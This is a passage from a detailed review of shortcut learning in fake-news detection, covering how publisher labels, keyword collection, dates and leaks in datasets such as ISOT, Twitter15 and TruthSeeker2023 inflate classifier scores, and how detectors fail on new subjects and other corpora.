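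Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, examined which rule a transformer called RoBERTa follows when a surface rule and a grammatical rule both fit every training label. For example, every positive sentence might contain the word "the" and have a main verb ending in "-ing". They then tested the model on sentences where the two rules disagreed. Versions pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rule, even when separate tests showed that they could recognise the grammatical feature. The published version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred the grammatical rule with some regularity. To do so reliably, it needed counterexamples to the surface rule in at most 1% of the training set, and sometimes needed none.

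This is the best evidence here that a transformer can avoid a shortcut, and it suggests that more pretraining helps. But the verb was in the sentence, so the model had all the information it needed to apply the better rule. Evidence about whether a headline is true is usually outside the headline. A pretrained transformer has learned some facts, which might help it flag as implausible a claim that a senate abolished a supreme court. But fine-tuning strengthens the use of those facts only if they reduce the training error, and they can't reduce it much if the wording already predicts nearly every label. Verma trained both kinds of model on the same articles and concluded that the transformer exploited the shortcut more efficiently than the linear model did.

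### Early evidence from headlines and style

Researchers had good reason to expect word counts to be useful. Schuster and colleagues point to a 1963 study in which Mosteller and Wallace used word counts to work out who wrote disputed historical documents. After the 2016 American election, researchers tried similar methods on fake news.

*This Just In* (Horne and Adalı, 2017) compared 75 real and 75 fake political stories, and a smaller BuzzFeed collection of 36 real and 35 fake ones. Fake headlines were longer, with more proper nouns and more words in capitals. One began "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails", while a real one was "Preexisting Conditions and Republican Plans to Replace Obamacare". In the larger set, a linear classifier with only four features, such as the share of very common words and the average word length, classified 78% of the headlines correctly.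 A similar classifier got 71% of the article bodies right, and guessing would have got half right. In the BuzzFeed set, accuracy was higher for bodies (77%) than for headlines (71%), so the evidence that both carry some signal is stronger than the evidence that headlines reveal more than bodies.

However, Horne and Adalı drew the larger set from lists of trusted and untrusted publishers, and the training and test articles came from the same publishers. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) objected that the classifier might be telling news sites apart rather than detecting fake news.

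Potthast and colleagues designed their own experiment to rule this out. They used 1,627 articles from nine publishers: three mainstream, three on the hyperpartisan left and three on the hyperpartisan right. BuzzFeed journalists had checked each article, and the researchers counted as fake the 299 that the journalists had rated mostly false or a mixture of true and false. They always tested the classifier on publishers absent from its training data.

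| Task, using style alone | F1 | F1 from giving every article the first label |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan or mainstream | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Satire or real news (a separate collection) | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Fake or real, within hyperpartisan news | 0.46 at best | 0.56 |

A style-based classifier could identify hyperpartisan news and satire, but it could hardly separate fake from real articles within hyperpartisan news. Precision is more informative here than recall, since a program that labels everything fake gets perfect recall. The classifier's precision was 0.43 at best, when 39% of the articles were fake, so a flagged article was barely more likely to be fake than one picked at random. Potthast and colleagues conclude that style-based fake-news detection "simply does not work in general". One collection of articles from seven days in 2016 can't establish such a broad claim, but the result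 does show how much a classifier's apparent success can depend on which articles it has to separate.

In another test, researchers trained a classifier only on right-wing and mainstream articles and then gave it left-wing ones. It labelled 74% of them right-wing. The classifier seems to have picked up a hyperpartisan style that both sides shared despite their political differences.

A detector can legitimately report that an article is written like satire or hyperpartisan news, and fact-checkers can use that for triage. In this collection, 36% of the hyperpartisan articles were fake, compared with 1% of the mainstream ones. The classifier found 89% of the hyperpartisan articles, and 69% of the articles it flagged were hyperpartisan. If it flags fake hyperpartisan articles as often as true ones, fact-checkers who used it as a first filter would read about 1,030 articles instead of 1,627, including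 roughly 260 of the 299 fakes. About 25% of the articles they read would be fake, compared with 18% of the whole collection.

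## How words become tied to labels in the training data

A classifier gives a word a large weight when the word occurs much more often under one label than under the other. Sometimes this imbalance comes from the news itself, because people who invent stories may favour certain subjects or phrases. But the way developers collect and label items can also create one, even for a word that has nothing to do with whether a text is true.

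### Labelling whole publishers

Developers who need hundreds of thousands of labelled articles can't check them one by one, so many give every article from a publisher the same label, based on the publisher's reputation. The NELA-GT collections use these source labels. The 2019 edition contains 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources, each rated reliable, mixed or unreliable using scores from seven fact-checking sites.

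*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) notes that labelling articles by publisher scales well and that experts mostly agree in their ratings of news sites. But articles from the same publisher vary in reliability. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a *Daily Mail* report that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and very similar to what the BBC and other highly rated sites published that day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because the *Daily Mail* published it.

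When the label depends only on the publisher, anything that identifies the publisher predicts the label perfectly, while the truth of the article predicts it only roughly. This is a bigger problem than wrong labels on single articles. To test whether classifiers rely on such clues, researchers compare results on a random split with results on publishers absent from the training data. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers made this comparison with the 2019 edition of NELA-GT in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, and Zhou and colleagues made it with the 2018 edition. In both cases, half of the articles were labelled reliable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

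| Classifier | Accuracy on a random split | Accuracy on new publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Bašić and colleagues: logistic regression | 83.75% | 74.48% |
| Bašić and colleagues: DistilBERT, a small transformer | 91.32% | 75.40% |
| Zhou and colleagues: logistic regression, titles only | 77.45% | 67.18% |
| Zhou and colleagues: RoBERTa, titles only | 85.22% | 70.40% |
| Zhou and colleagues: RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.94% | 80.36% |

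Every classifier did worse on new publishers, and the transformers' performance fell the most. DistilBERT was almost eight points better than logistic regression on the random split but only one point better on new publishers. The last figure in the table is an average over five runs that varied widely. Part of the reason for the drop is that the logistic regression's most heavily weighted features included the names of news outlets, such as "tass", "ap", "natural news" and "breitbart". Bašić and colleagues conclude that the models were at least partly learning the features of particular news sources.

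An accuracy of 75% is still well above 50%, so the classifiers had also learned something that carries over to new publishers. It may be a style that unreliable publishers share, like the hyperpartisan style that Potthast and colleagues found on both the left and the right. But the test articles have source labels too, so the 75% measures how well a classifier can guess the reputation of an unfamiliar publisher, not how well it can tell true articles from false ones.

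### Searching for posts by keyword

Developers often build collections of social media posts around events. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) describes the usual procedure. Developers take keywords from a claim that a fact-checking site has judged, search Twitter for them, keep the most influential posts, and give all of those posts the claim's label. Twitter15, a widely used collection, has 1,490 posts about 298 events, and its companion Twitter16 has 818 posts about 182 events.

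The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it have the label "true", and 78 of them contain the words "paul walker". A random split puts some of these posts in the training portion and some in the test portion, so a classifier that has learned to link the name to the label "true" will get nearly all of the test posts about him right. The same link would also favour the label "true" for a post claiming that he was still alive. Some posts in the collection have identical texts, so memorising posts also improves the score.

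Nobody reads each post closely under this procedure, so some labels are wrong. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 came down in 2014, Snopes rated a claim about it false because the image was fabricated. The keyword search also found a post that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph, and that post entered Twitter15 as false. Such errors strengthen the tie between word and label because they give posts with the same keywords the same label, whatever the posts say.

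Wu and Hooi tested eight existing detectors, first with events mixed across the training and test data, then with no test events in the training data. The collections have four labels (true, false, unverified and not a rumour), so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best accuracy fell from 90.2% to 44.3% on Twitter16, from 89.2% to 42.8% on Twitter15, and from 69.2% to 43.4% on PHEME. PHEME's developers labelled each post separately, and Wu and Hooi take its smaller drop as a sign that labelling whole events adds to the bias. The comparison is only suggestive, because PHEME also differs in other ways, such as covering only nine events.

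Developers can also create a cue by merging datasets. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several earlier datasets to balance their labels. In Twitter16, every post from one of these datasets is true, and those posts spread quickly and drew relatively few responses. Wu and Hooi gave a simple classifier only the number of responses to each post and the period over which they arrived. It correctly classified 55.6% of posts about new events, more than any of the eight detectors.

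Their own detector adds information about how each account writes, and on Twitter16 it beat the best of the eight by about 21 points, a real improvement on new events. But they split the training and test data by event, not by account, and most accounts in Twitter15 post mainly under one label. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognising familiar accounts, which would be a form of the shortcut that source labelling creates.

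TruthSeeker2023 uses keyword search on a much larger scale. Its developers began with about 1,400 claims judged by the fact-checking site PolitiFact and produced 180,000 labelled tweets, nearly 130 per claim on average. A handful of claims can therefore determine the label of almost every tweet that contains a particular name. Thibault and colleagues counted 10,620 false items and 44 true ones containing "Biden", and 2,584 false and no true ones containing "Harris". Nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, except those containing "Trump", of which 3,651 are false and 6,229 true. Outside politics, tweets containing "vaccines" or "pfizer" are always labelled false, and those containing "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true.

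These counts reflect which claims the developers started from more than how often people lie about each politician. A detector trained on this data would still be likely to flag an accurate report that Harris gave a speech.

### Collecting true and false items at different times

Dates can also reveal the label. The first digits of a tweet's ID indicate when the tweet was posted. In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) gave a classifier only the first three digits of each ID in Twitter16. It matched the best published detectors because posts with different labels came from different periods.

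A text classifier isn't given the ID, but the text it is given reflects what people were talking about at the time. If the fake items come from the months before an election and the real ones from the months after it, "debate" will point to fake and "inauguration" to real, even if people lied equally often in both periods. Collecting both kinds of item over the same months removes most of this cue, but not the others. All the articles in the 2019 edition of NELA-GT are from 2019, and the classifiers still learned to recognize the publishers.

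### What fact-checkers choose to check

A fact-checker's verdict on a particular claim is a much better label than a publisher's reputation. But fact-checkers have to choose which claims to check, so a dataset built from their verdicts reflects those choices.

FakeNewsNet takes its labels from PolitiFact and from GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity gossip. Zhou and colleagues trained logistic regression on the titles alone. The strongest signs of an unreliable article were mostly celebrity names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", while "season" and "awards" pointed to a reliable one. They attribute this to how the articles were selected, since most of the unreliable ones had clickbait titles about celebrities. The classifier was about 78% accurate. A transformer, which was far larger and read the article as well as the title, reached only 81%.

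Fact-checkers also spend most of their time on claims that turn out to be false. In FakeCovid, a collection from 92 fact-checking sites, about 94% of the claims are false and fewer than 1% are true, according to Thibault and colleagues' categories. Anyone who wants a balanced dataset has to find true items elsewhere, and news outlets are the obvious source. The true and false items then come from different kinds of websites.

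In IFND, a dataset of Indian news, some words appear mostly under one label. Its true items come from outlets such as *The Statesman*, and many of its false ones come from the columns of fact-checking sites. "Fact" appears in 9,367 false items and 17 true ones, "viral" in 2,812 false and 59 true, and "court" in 82 false and 937 true. "Fact" and "viral" seem to be words that fact-checkers use to describe a rumour, rather than words used by the people who spread it. If so, a detector trained on IFND may partly be learning to recognise fact-checks, and might flag an accurate article as false because it debunks a rumour.

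Some researchers try to remove the giveaway words. For *Headline-Based Indonesian Political Misinformation Classification*, Yudanto, Qonita and colleagues (2026) took false headlines from the fact-checking site TurnBackHoax and valid ones from the politics section of DetikNews. They deleted words such as "viral" and "video", as well as the tag "[salah]" ("wrong"), which the fact-checkers put in front of headlines. They also left out the article texts because early experiments with full articles had produced much higher scores, which they suspected came from patterns specific to each source.

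Yudanto and colleagues' best model was still 90.25% accurate on a random split, but they warn that it may depend on what remains of each source's style. Their collection can't show whether it does, because it has one website per label and no split would separate DetikNews's house style from the label "valid". The ISOT collection, which Verma studies, has a similar weakness because all of its real articles come from Reuters.

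### Forty words and a date

Thibault and colleagues collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 45 of them closely: 36 of short claims, including tweets, and 9 of longer texts. For each dataset they could test, they trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label. Its only information about a text was which of the dataset's 40 most frequent words it used, excluding very common ones such as "the". That is too little information to check a claim, so a high score means that the words themselves predict the label.

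They also trained a forest on the date alone, where a dataset included one, or on the first three digits of the tweet ID. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false items, as a percentage. Random guessing gets about 50%.

The researchers could run the word test on 26 claim datasets and 8 datasets of longer texts. They flagged six of each.

| Flagged dataset | Type | Score from 40 words | Score from the date |
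|---|---|---|---|
| BanFakeNews | Longer texts | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| ISOT | Longer texts | 91.8 | 87.7 |
| TI-CNN | Longer texts | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| IFND | Claims | 82.2 | not tested |
| MM-COVID | Claims | 77.1 | not tested |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | Longer texts | 72.2 | not tested |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Claims | 66.8 | not tested |
| Twitter16 | Claims | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| Celebrity | Longer texts | 64.0 | not tested |
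| Twitter15 | Claims | 62.2 | 85.6 |
| CT-FAN | Longer texts | 62.2 | not tested |
| CoAID | Claims | 60.9 | 48.3 |

BenjaminPoliticalNews comes from Horne and Adalı, so their early results on headlines and style may also partly reflect subject matter. A flag shows only that a particular detector could rely on the 40 words. Some of the predictive power may be genuine, since false stories do cluster around certain subjects, but scores near 90 from 40 words are hard to explain that way.

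Twenty of the 26 claim datasets passed the word test, but a dataset can pass and still contain shortcuts. Rumors, a dataset built from Snopes, scored 45.6 on words but 74.2 on dates. The word test also has little power when a dataset covers many subjects, because each of the 40 words then appears in few items and the forest cannot distinguish between items that contain none of them. This probably explains why some datasets scored far below 50, such as FaVIQ at 34.8. A name that appears in only one event could still predict the label of every item about that event.

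The test also leaves out very common words, so it misses any shortcuts that depend on them. In FakeNewsNet, "at" and "the" were among the five strongest signs of a reliable title. The test ignores word order, punctuation and length as well. Thibault and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset can pass all their checks and still contain shortcuts.

### Claims that the text leaves open

The same researchers asked whether the claims could be judged at all. One of their examples, "The senator said the earth is flat", cannot be assessed without knowing which senator it refers to. Eight human experts labelled 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and an AI model labelled 8,700. They sorted the claims by whether an AI system could judge them as written, only with a web search, or not even then. The human experts disagreed on almost a quarter of the claims that more than one of them had labelled. But each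 of the nine annotators, including the AI, found at least half of the claims impossible to assess without outside evidence. In most of the datasets, fewer than 75% of the claims could be assessed even with a search. Longer texts could be assessed more often, probably because they supply more context, though only the AI labelled those.

Training on claims like these favors shortcuts. A rule about veracity doesn't help with the claim about the senator, so without a cue a classifier can do no better than output 0.5, which gives a penalty of 0.69 whatever the label is. If 90% of the training items containing "senator" are labeled "fake", a classifier that outputs 0.9 for all of them has an average penalty of about 0.33. That is roughly half the penalty without the cue, and training has no better rule to find.

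Detectors that rely on the shortcut can also score higher in testing. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of true and false claims, and nobody can judge half of the claims from the text. A detector that judges the other half correctly and guesses on these will be right 75% of the time. A detector that follows a cue matching the label on 90% of the whole set will score 90%. Thibault and colleagues warn that a comparison on such data may find "the best shortcut learner".

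GPT-4o with web search also tended to do better on datasets with more assessable claims, with a correlation of 0.56 across datasets. Within a dataset, however, knowing that a claim was assessable hardly helped to predict whether GPT-4o would get it right. A system can guess correctly on a vague claim or may have seen it before, and the assessability labels are noisy.

### GPT-4 and the trouble with accuracy

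Thibault and colleagues ran early 2024 versions of GPT-4 on 24 of the claim datasets as a baseline for other researchers. They didn't train GPT-4 on any of these datasets, so it had much less opportunity to learn the ties between words and labels. It answered without searching the web in one condition, and in the other it could send questions to a second model, which searched the web and summarised the results.

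Search raised GPT-4's F1 on 14 datasets and lowered it on 10. F1 rose from 42.0% to 56.5% on IFND and from 81.4% to 90.6% on a Snopes dataset, but fell from 80.7% to 69.5% on Rumors. On Twitter16, GPT-4 scored 55.8% without search and 49.2% with it, while the forest given only part of the tweet ID scored 95.9%. The researchers consider the lower scores more realistic. Even these may be too high in places, because some of the claims may have been in GPT-4's training data. Search can also return pages published after the claim. In tests of a different detector, *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) estimates that such a benchmark overstates performance by 6.3 points, of which at most 3.1 come from hindsight.

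The scores can also be too low. Two of the researchers read GPT-4 with search's explanations for 100 answers that differed from the labels in LIAR-New, a PolitiFact dataset. They judged 55 of the answers not wrong, 30 wrong, and 15 open to interpretation. In MM-COVID, they agreed that 39 of 70 such answers were not wrong and that only 3 were wrong. PolitiFact had rated one claim about inflation mostly true in April 2022, but the system called it false based on figures from January 2024.

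For that reason, Thibault and colleagues regard accuracy and F1 as a reasonable lower bound on these systems' performance, but a very poor upper bound. They argue that these measures alone can't fairly compare a system that explains itself with one that only outputs a label. The exact counts are uncertain, since before discussing the cases, the two readers agreed on only 60% of those from LIAR-New and 44% of those from MM-COVID. A defensible explanation also doesn't always make an answer useful. A version of the system rejected the claim "Vietnam is a place" because Vietnam is a country, which would have misled a user who saw only the word "false".

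## What 99% accuracy on a popular news corpus measures

Researchers have been getting near-perfect scores for years on ISOT, a collection whose real articles all come from Reuters. In *Transforming Fake News*, Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) report that ISOT's creators classified 92% of articles correctly using only counts of single words, and that a later team reached 99.8%. Recent papers still use ISOT as a benchmark, including *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) and *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (2026).

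Accuracy this high is suspicious because an article's text seldom contains the evidence needed to judge whether the article is true. In a preprint, Verma, an independent researcher, examined what such scores measure. The audit is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed, but the code is public, so others can rerun it. Verma kept the classifiers simple and changed the data, so that a change in accuracy would reflect a property of the corpus.

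About half of ISOT's 44,898 articles are fake and come from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. The truthful articles come from a single news agency, although the University of Victoria, which hosts the collection, describes them as coming from "different legitimate news sites". Anyone relying on that description would expect more variety.

### Three leaks

A leak is information in a dataset that reveals the label but would be missing or meaningless in real use. Verma found three leaks in ISOT.

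The most complete leak is the subject field, a topic tag that comes with each article. Real articles are tagged either "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have six other tags, such as "left-news" and "Middle-east". No tag occurs in both classes. In a metadata-only test, a classifier given just the tag had an F1 of 1.000, so any detector with access to this field could succeed without using the article's text. The problem is easy to miss, and *FakeSwarm* (2023) wrongly states that the subjects of the two classes overlap and so don't help tell them apart.

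Another leak is the agency's name, which appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Reuters stories usually open with a city followed by "(Reuters)". *FakeSwarm* did remove this tag, and describes the result as "as objective and unbiased as possible".

The remaining leak comes from duplicate articles. ISOT contains 6,251 repeated article bodies, nearly all of them fake news. When Verma split the collection at random without removing them, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.37%) also appeared word for word in the training portion, so a classifier could get those right by memorising them.

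Verma measured the effect of each leak with logistic regression:

| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Headline and body, with no clean-up | 0.9935 |
| Headline and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Headline and body, agency name removed | 0.9886 |
| Headline and body, both removed | 0.9814 |

Removing the leaks lowers the score only slightly, from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The gap to a perfect 1 nearly triples, so the leaks did hide a good share of the errors, but errors are rare even without them. Verma overstates the effect of duplicates in writing that about a fifth of the original test score reflects memorised text. A classifier that gets about 98% of unseen articles right would have got nearly all of the duplicates right anyway.

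### A style, not a list of words

If the classifier relied on a few giveaway words, deleting them should make it perform much worse. Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights in the logistic regression, removed the strongest from the vocabulary along with any word pairs containing them, and measured F1 again.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
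| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

Even without its 1,000 strongest words, the classifier performs far better than guessing. Many words each help a little to distinguish the two classes, so when some are missing, the classifier can rely on others.

Other tests also suggest that the difference is easy to find. Headlines alone gave an F1 of 0.9265, even without the capitals that fake headlines are known for. Cutting the vocabulary from 50,000 entries to 5,000 slightly improved the score. Training on 135 articles gave an F1 of 0.68, and training on 543 gave 0.93. Verma argues that a task requiring real inference would not usually become this easy after a few hundred examples. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but learning from so few examples shows only that the classes differ in some obvious way, not what the difference is.

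The strongest signs of a real article include "said", the days of the week, and "factbox", all typical of news-agency copy. The strongest signs of a fake one include "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from the way websites present stories and credit pictures. Verma concludes that the shortcut is a register, or whole manner of writing, rather than a particular word.

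"Style" may be slightly too narrow. The twenty most heavily weighted words also include "obama", "hillary", "gop" and "minister", which relate more to subject than to style. Nearly half of the real articles are world news, while much of the fake material concerns American politics, so a classifier could label many articles correctly by recognising their subject. The deletion test can't separate style from subject, because both would be spread over thousands of words. Verma's broader conclusion, that a high score on ISOT measures how well a program can separate sources and topics, fits the results better.

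Developers can't fix this collection by deleting a list of suspicious words. A list of the detector's top ten words would also give users a poor idea of what it depends on, because the detector would do almost as well with all ten removed.

### Two ways to score a ranking

F1 depends on the detector's threshold. To find out whether a detector still ranks fake articles above real ones when its threshold is wrong, researchers use metrics that depend only on the ranking. Two of these metrics matter for the rest of the audit.

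AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the measure Zech and colleagues used for their X-rays. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. When Verma shuffled the labels to check the program, the AUC was 0.4974, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each fake article, going down the ranking from the highest score. If a detector ranks five articles in the order fake, real, real, fake, real, precision is 1 out of 1 at the first fake article and 2 out of 4 at the second, so average precision is 0.75. The fake article ranks higher in four of the six possible pairs of one fake and one real article, so AUC is 0.67.

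If we replace each real article with ten in the same place, AUC is still 0.67, but precision at the lower fake article is now 2 out of 22, and average precision drops to 0.55. Unlike AUC, average precision therefore depends on the base rate, which here is the share of fake articles. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out that a random ranking has an average precision equal to the base rate.

### New subjects

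Verma's main shifted test divides the collection by subject tag. Verma trained the classifiers on Reuters stories about American politics and fake articles with three of the six tags, then tested them on Reuters world news and fake articles with the other three tags. In another test, Verma trained them on earlier articles and tested them on later ones. Before both tests, Verma removed the duplicates, the subject field and the agency's name.

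The table compares Verma's best linear classifier with DistilBERT, the small transformer. The linear classifier is a "passive-aggressive" model, which adjusts its weights only after an output that was wrong or only narrowly correct. Its F1 on the random split is 0.9905, slightly higher than logistic regression's 0.9814.

| Test | Base rate | Linear: F1 | Linear: average precision | Linear: AUC | DistilBERT: F1 | DistilBERT: average precision | DistilBERT: AUC |
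|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| New subjects | 11.9% | 0.8067 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 | 0.2592 | 0.8711 | 0.9654 |
| Later dates | 11.3% | 0.9774 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 | 0.9922 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

On new subjects, the linear classifier still flagged 95% of the fake articles, but its precision fell from 0.99 to 0.70, meaning that three in ten of the articles it flagged were real. AUC barely changed, so reporting only AUC would have hidden the problem.

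The base rate also fell, from 46.1% to 11.9%, which by itself reduces precision. When Verma randomly dropped real articles from the test set until the base rate was back to 46.1%, F1 rose to 0.9427. Verma attributes most of the fall in F1 to the changed base rate and a badly placed threshold, and a smaller part to a loss of discrimination.

This overstates the importance of the change in base rate. On the random split, the classifier flagged 24 of 4,186 real articles as fake, or 0.57%. If that rate and its recall had stayed the same, its F1 at the new base rate would have been about 0.973. Verma's figures imply that on new subjects it flagged about 5.5% of real articles, nearly ten times the rate on the random split.

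| | Base rate 46.1% | Base rate 11.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates from the random split | 0.9905 | about 0.973 (calculated) |
| Error rates on new subjects | 0.9427 | 0.8067 |

The change in base rate alone lowers F1 by less than 2 points, and the change in error rates alone lowers it by about 5. Together they lower it by 18, because the extra false alarms come from a much larger pool of real articles. The test on later dates supports this calculation, since its base rate is about the same and its F1 was 0.9774.

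Part of the rise in false alarms comes from the threshold. With the best threshold for the new subjects, F1 would have been 0.8887. But a developer would need labelled articles on those subjects to find that threshold, and usually wouldn't have them.

The rest is a loss in ranking. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 on new subjects, and most of that drop is a genuine loss, as Verma says. Verma's reason, that average precision is immune to the base rate, is wrong, as the five-article example shows. But on later dates, where the base rate was nearly the same as on new subjects, average precision was 0.9964, so about 4.9 of the 5.2 points lost on new subjects have some other cause.

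That cause is hard to identify. The tags stand for topics, but Verma notes that they also reflect sub-publications and the time of collection, so the test changes several things at once. The test is also milder than it may look, because every real article still comes from Reuters. The politics and world desks presumably share many habits of style, which the classifier could still use. A test with real articles from a different agency or newspaper might well have produced a larger drop.

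### A better model does worse

DistilBERT beat the linear classifier on the random split but did much worse on new subjects, where its F1 was 0.2592. It caught nearly every fake article only because it flagged so many articles. Its precision of 0.1489 implies that it flagged about 80% of the test articles, including roughly three quarters of the genuine Reuters world news.

Developers would have had no warning of this. They usually choose between versions of a model by comparing their scores on a validation set, which is data they hold back for tuning. DistilBERT's validation F1 was 0.9995, higher than in the random-split experiment. The validation articles came from the same subjects as the training articles, so the network's shortcut worked on them too.

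The network could still rank articles, though. Its AUC was 0.9654, and its average precision was 0.8711, compared with 0.119 for a random ranking. With the best possible threshold, its F1 would have been 0.8023. DistilBERT may have learned to recognise Reuters stories about American politics, the only real articles in its training data, and given a high fake score to anything else. World news would then get high scores, and fake articles slightly higher ones. Verma's results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

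This result is the main basis for Verma's conclusion that the transformer exploits the shortcut more efficiently. The finding holds up well for this network. Verma trained it five times with different random seeds, and its average precision on new subjects had a mean of 0.861. Even the best run, at 0.9232, scored below the linear classifier.

But Verma trained only one small transformer and didn't try other settings. DistilBERT's input also kept punctuation and digits, which the linear classifier's input lacked. Verma argues that this gave DistilBERT an advantage and so can't explain its failure. It might still explain part of the failure, because punctuation varies with house style, and the way Reuters uses dashes and quotation marks gives the network more ways to recognise Reuters.

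Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei found the opposite order in a different test. They trained models on ISOT and tested them on the Combined Corpus, a set of nearly 80,000 articles from a wider range of sources and topics, about half of them fake. Logistic regression was 64% accurate, and three transformers were between 67% and 71%. This small advantage shows that larger models don't always do worse when the data changes. All of the models did far worse than on ISOT, where the transformers were about 99% accurate.

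### Later articles are not a hard test

Testing on later articles is a common way to make an evaluation more realistic, since a detector in use always faces news published after its training. On ISOT, this barely affected either model's performance. When Verma restored the base rate to 46.1%, the linear classifier's F1 was 0.9914, within the margin of error of its score on the random split.

The likely reason is that the publishers stayed the same. Reuters kept much the same style throughout the period, and the unreliable websites apparently did too. A shortcut based on house style will keep working on any split that has the same publishers in the training and test sets. However, *Yesterday's News* (2024) cites work on other collections in which detectors' performance fell quickly on later events.

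### Testing on other collections

For a harder test, Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and gave them 1,267 statements from LIAR, a collection of political claims that PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Verma treated the three lowest ratings as fake, so 43.6% of the statements counted as fake.

The models ranked these statements little better than chance. AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than a program that called every statement real, which would have been right 56.35% of the time. Every statement contained at least one word from the ISOT vocabulary, so the linear classifiers never received an empty input.

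Verma calls this the decisive test, but it has a serious weakness. As Verma acknowledges, it can't separate the change of source from the change of format. LIAR's statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average 415. LIAR's statements are also single claims with no headlines, picture credits or reporting style. A detector could fail on them because they are so short, or because they are a different kind of text.

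Models trained on LIAR also perform poorly on it, and *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection* (2025) considers the uneven mix of ratings and the ambiguity of the text as possible reasons. If the wording of a LIAR statement contains little evidence of its rating, no training set would prepare a text classifier to rate it. An AUC of 0.57 shows that training on ISOT doesn't prepare a model to judge short claims, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar articles.

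Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, ran the missing test on whole articles. They trained BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, on ISOT, tested it on three collections, and reported accuracy and macro F1.

| Test collection | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Articles from a 2018 Kaggle competition | 0.548 | 0.354 |
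| FakeNewsNet | 0.285 | 0.224 |

A program would get the same scores on the Kaggle articles by giving practically every article the same label. About a quarter of the FakeNewsNet articles are fake, so a model that is only 28.5% accurate there must have flagged most of the real ones as fake. Blackledge and Atapour-Abarghouei's DistilBERT made the same error to a lesser degree, flagging more than half of the real articles in the Combined Corpus. Together with Verma's result on world news, these findings suggest that a transformer trained on ISOT tends to label articles as fake when they don't resemble the Reuters copy it was trained on.

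Verma removed the agency's name, but neither of these article-level studies reports doing so. Their models may have learned to flag articles that lacked the word "Reuters", which would be a cruder shortcut than writing style. Kishi and colleagues also don't report AUC, so their model may have kept some ability to rank articles, as Verma's DistilBERT did. FakeNewsNet is mostly entertainment news, so the subject changed along with the publishers. The change of subject is probably not the whole explanation, because *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025) cites a study in which accuracy fell by about 30% between two collections of political news.

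The results were much better in the other direction, when models trained on other corpora were tested on ISOT. A model that Kishi and colleagues trained on the Kaggle articles had a macro F1 of 0.631 on new Kaggle articles and 0.816 on ISOT. Another, trained on the 2019 edition of NELA-GT with its source labels, reached 0.961 on ISOT. ISOT's two classes evidently differ so much that even a model trained on other publishers can separate them. A high score on ISOT is therefore weak evidence that a detector is good, even if the detector never trained on ISOT.

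Verma attributes the problem to the fact that no publisher in the collection has both true and false articles, so a model trained on it cannot learn to distinguish an unreliable source from an untrue story. Verma suggests building collections that include both kinds from the same publisher, for example by pairing articles that a newspaper later retracted or corrected with sound ones from that newspaper.

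## What happens when events or wording change

On ISOT, Verma's detectors did much worse on new subjects but not on later articles, so time alone does no harm. A detector fails when the cues it relies on are no longer associated with the same labels. ISOT's publishers kept their house styles from year to year, but the people in the news change constantly, and a language model can rewrite any article in a different style.

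### Names that change labels

In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) counted how often certain names appeared in fake and real posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They compared their training posts, from 2010 to 2017, with posts from 2018.

| Name | Posts, 2010–2017 | Share fake | Posts, 2018 | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
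| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Nanjing | 158 | 69% | 51 | 8% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Beijing | 543 | 51% | 197 | 32% |
| Apple | 66 | 62% | 86 | 74% |

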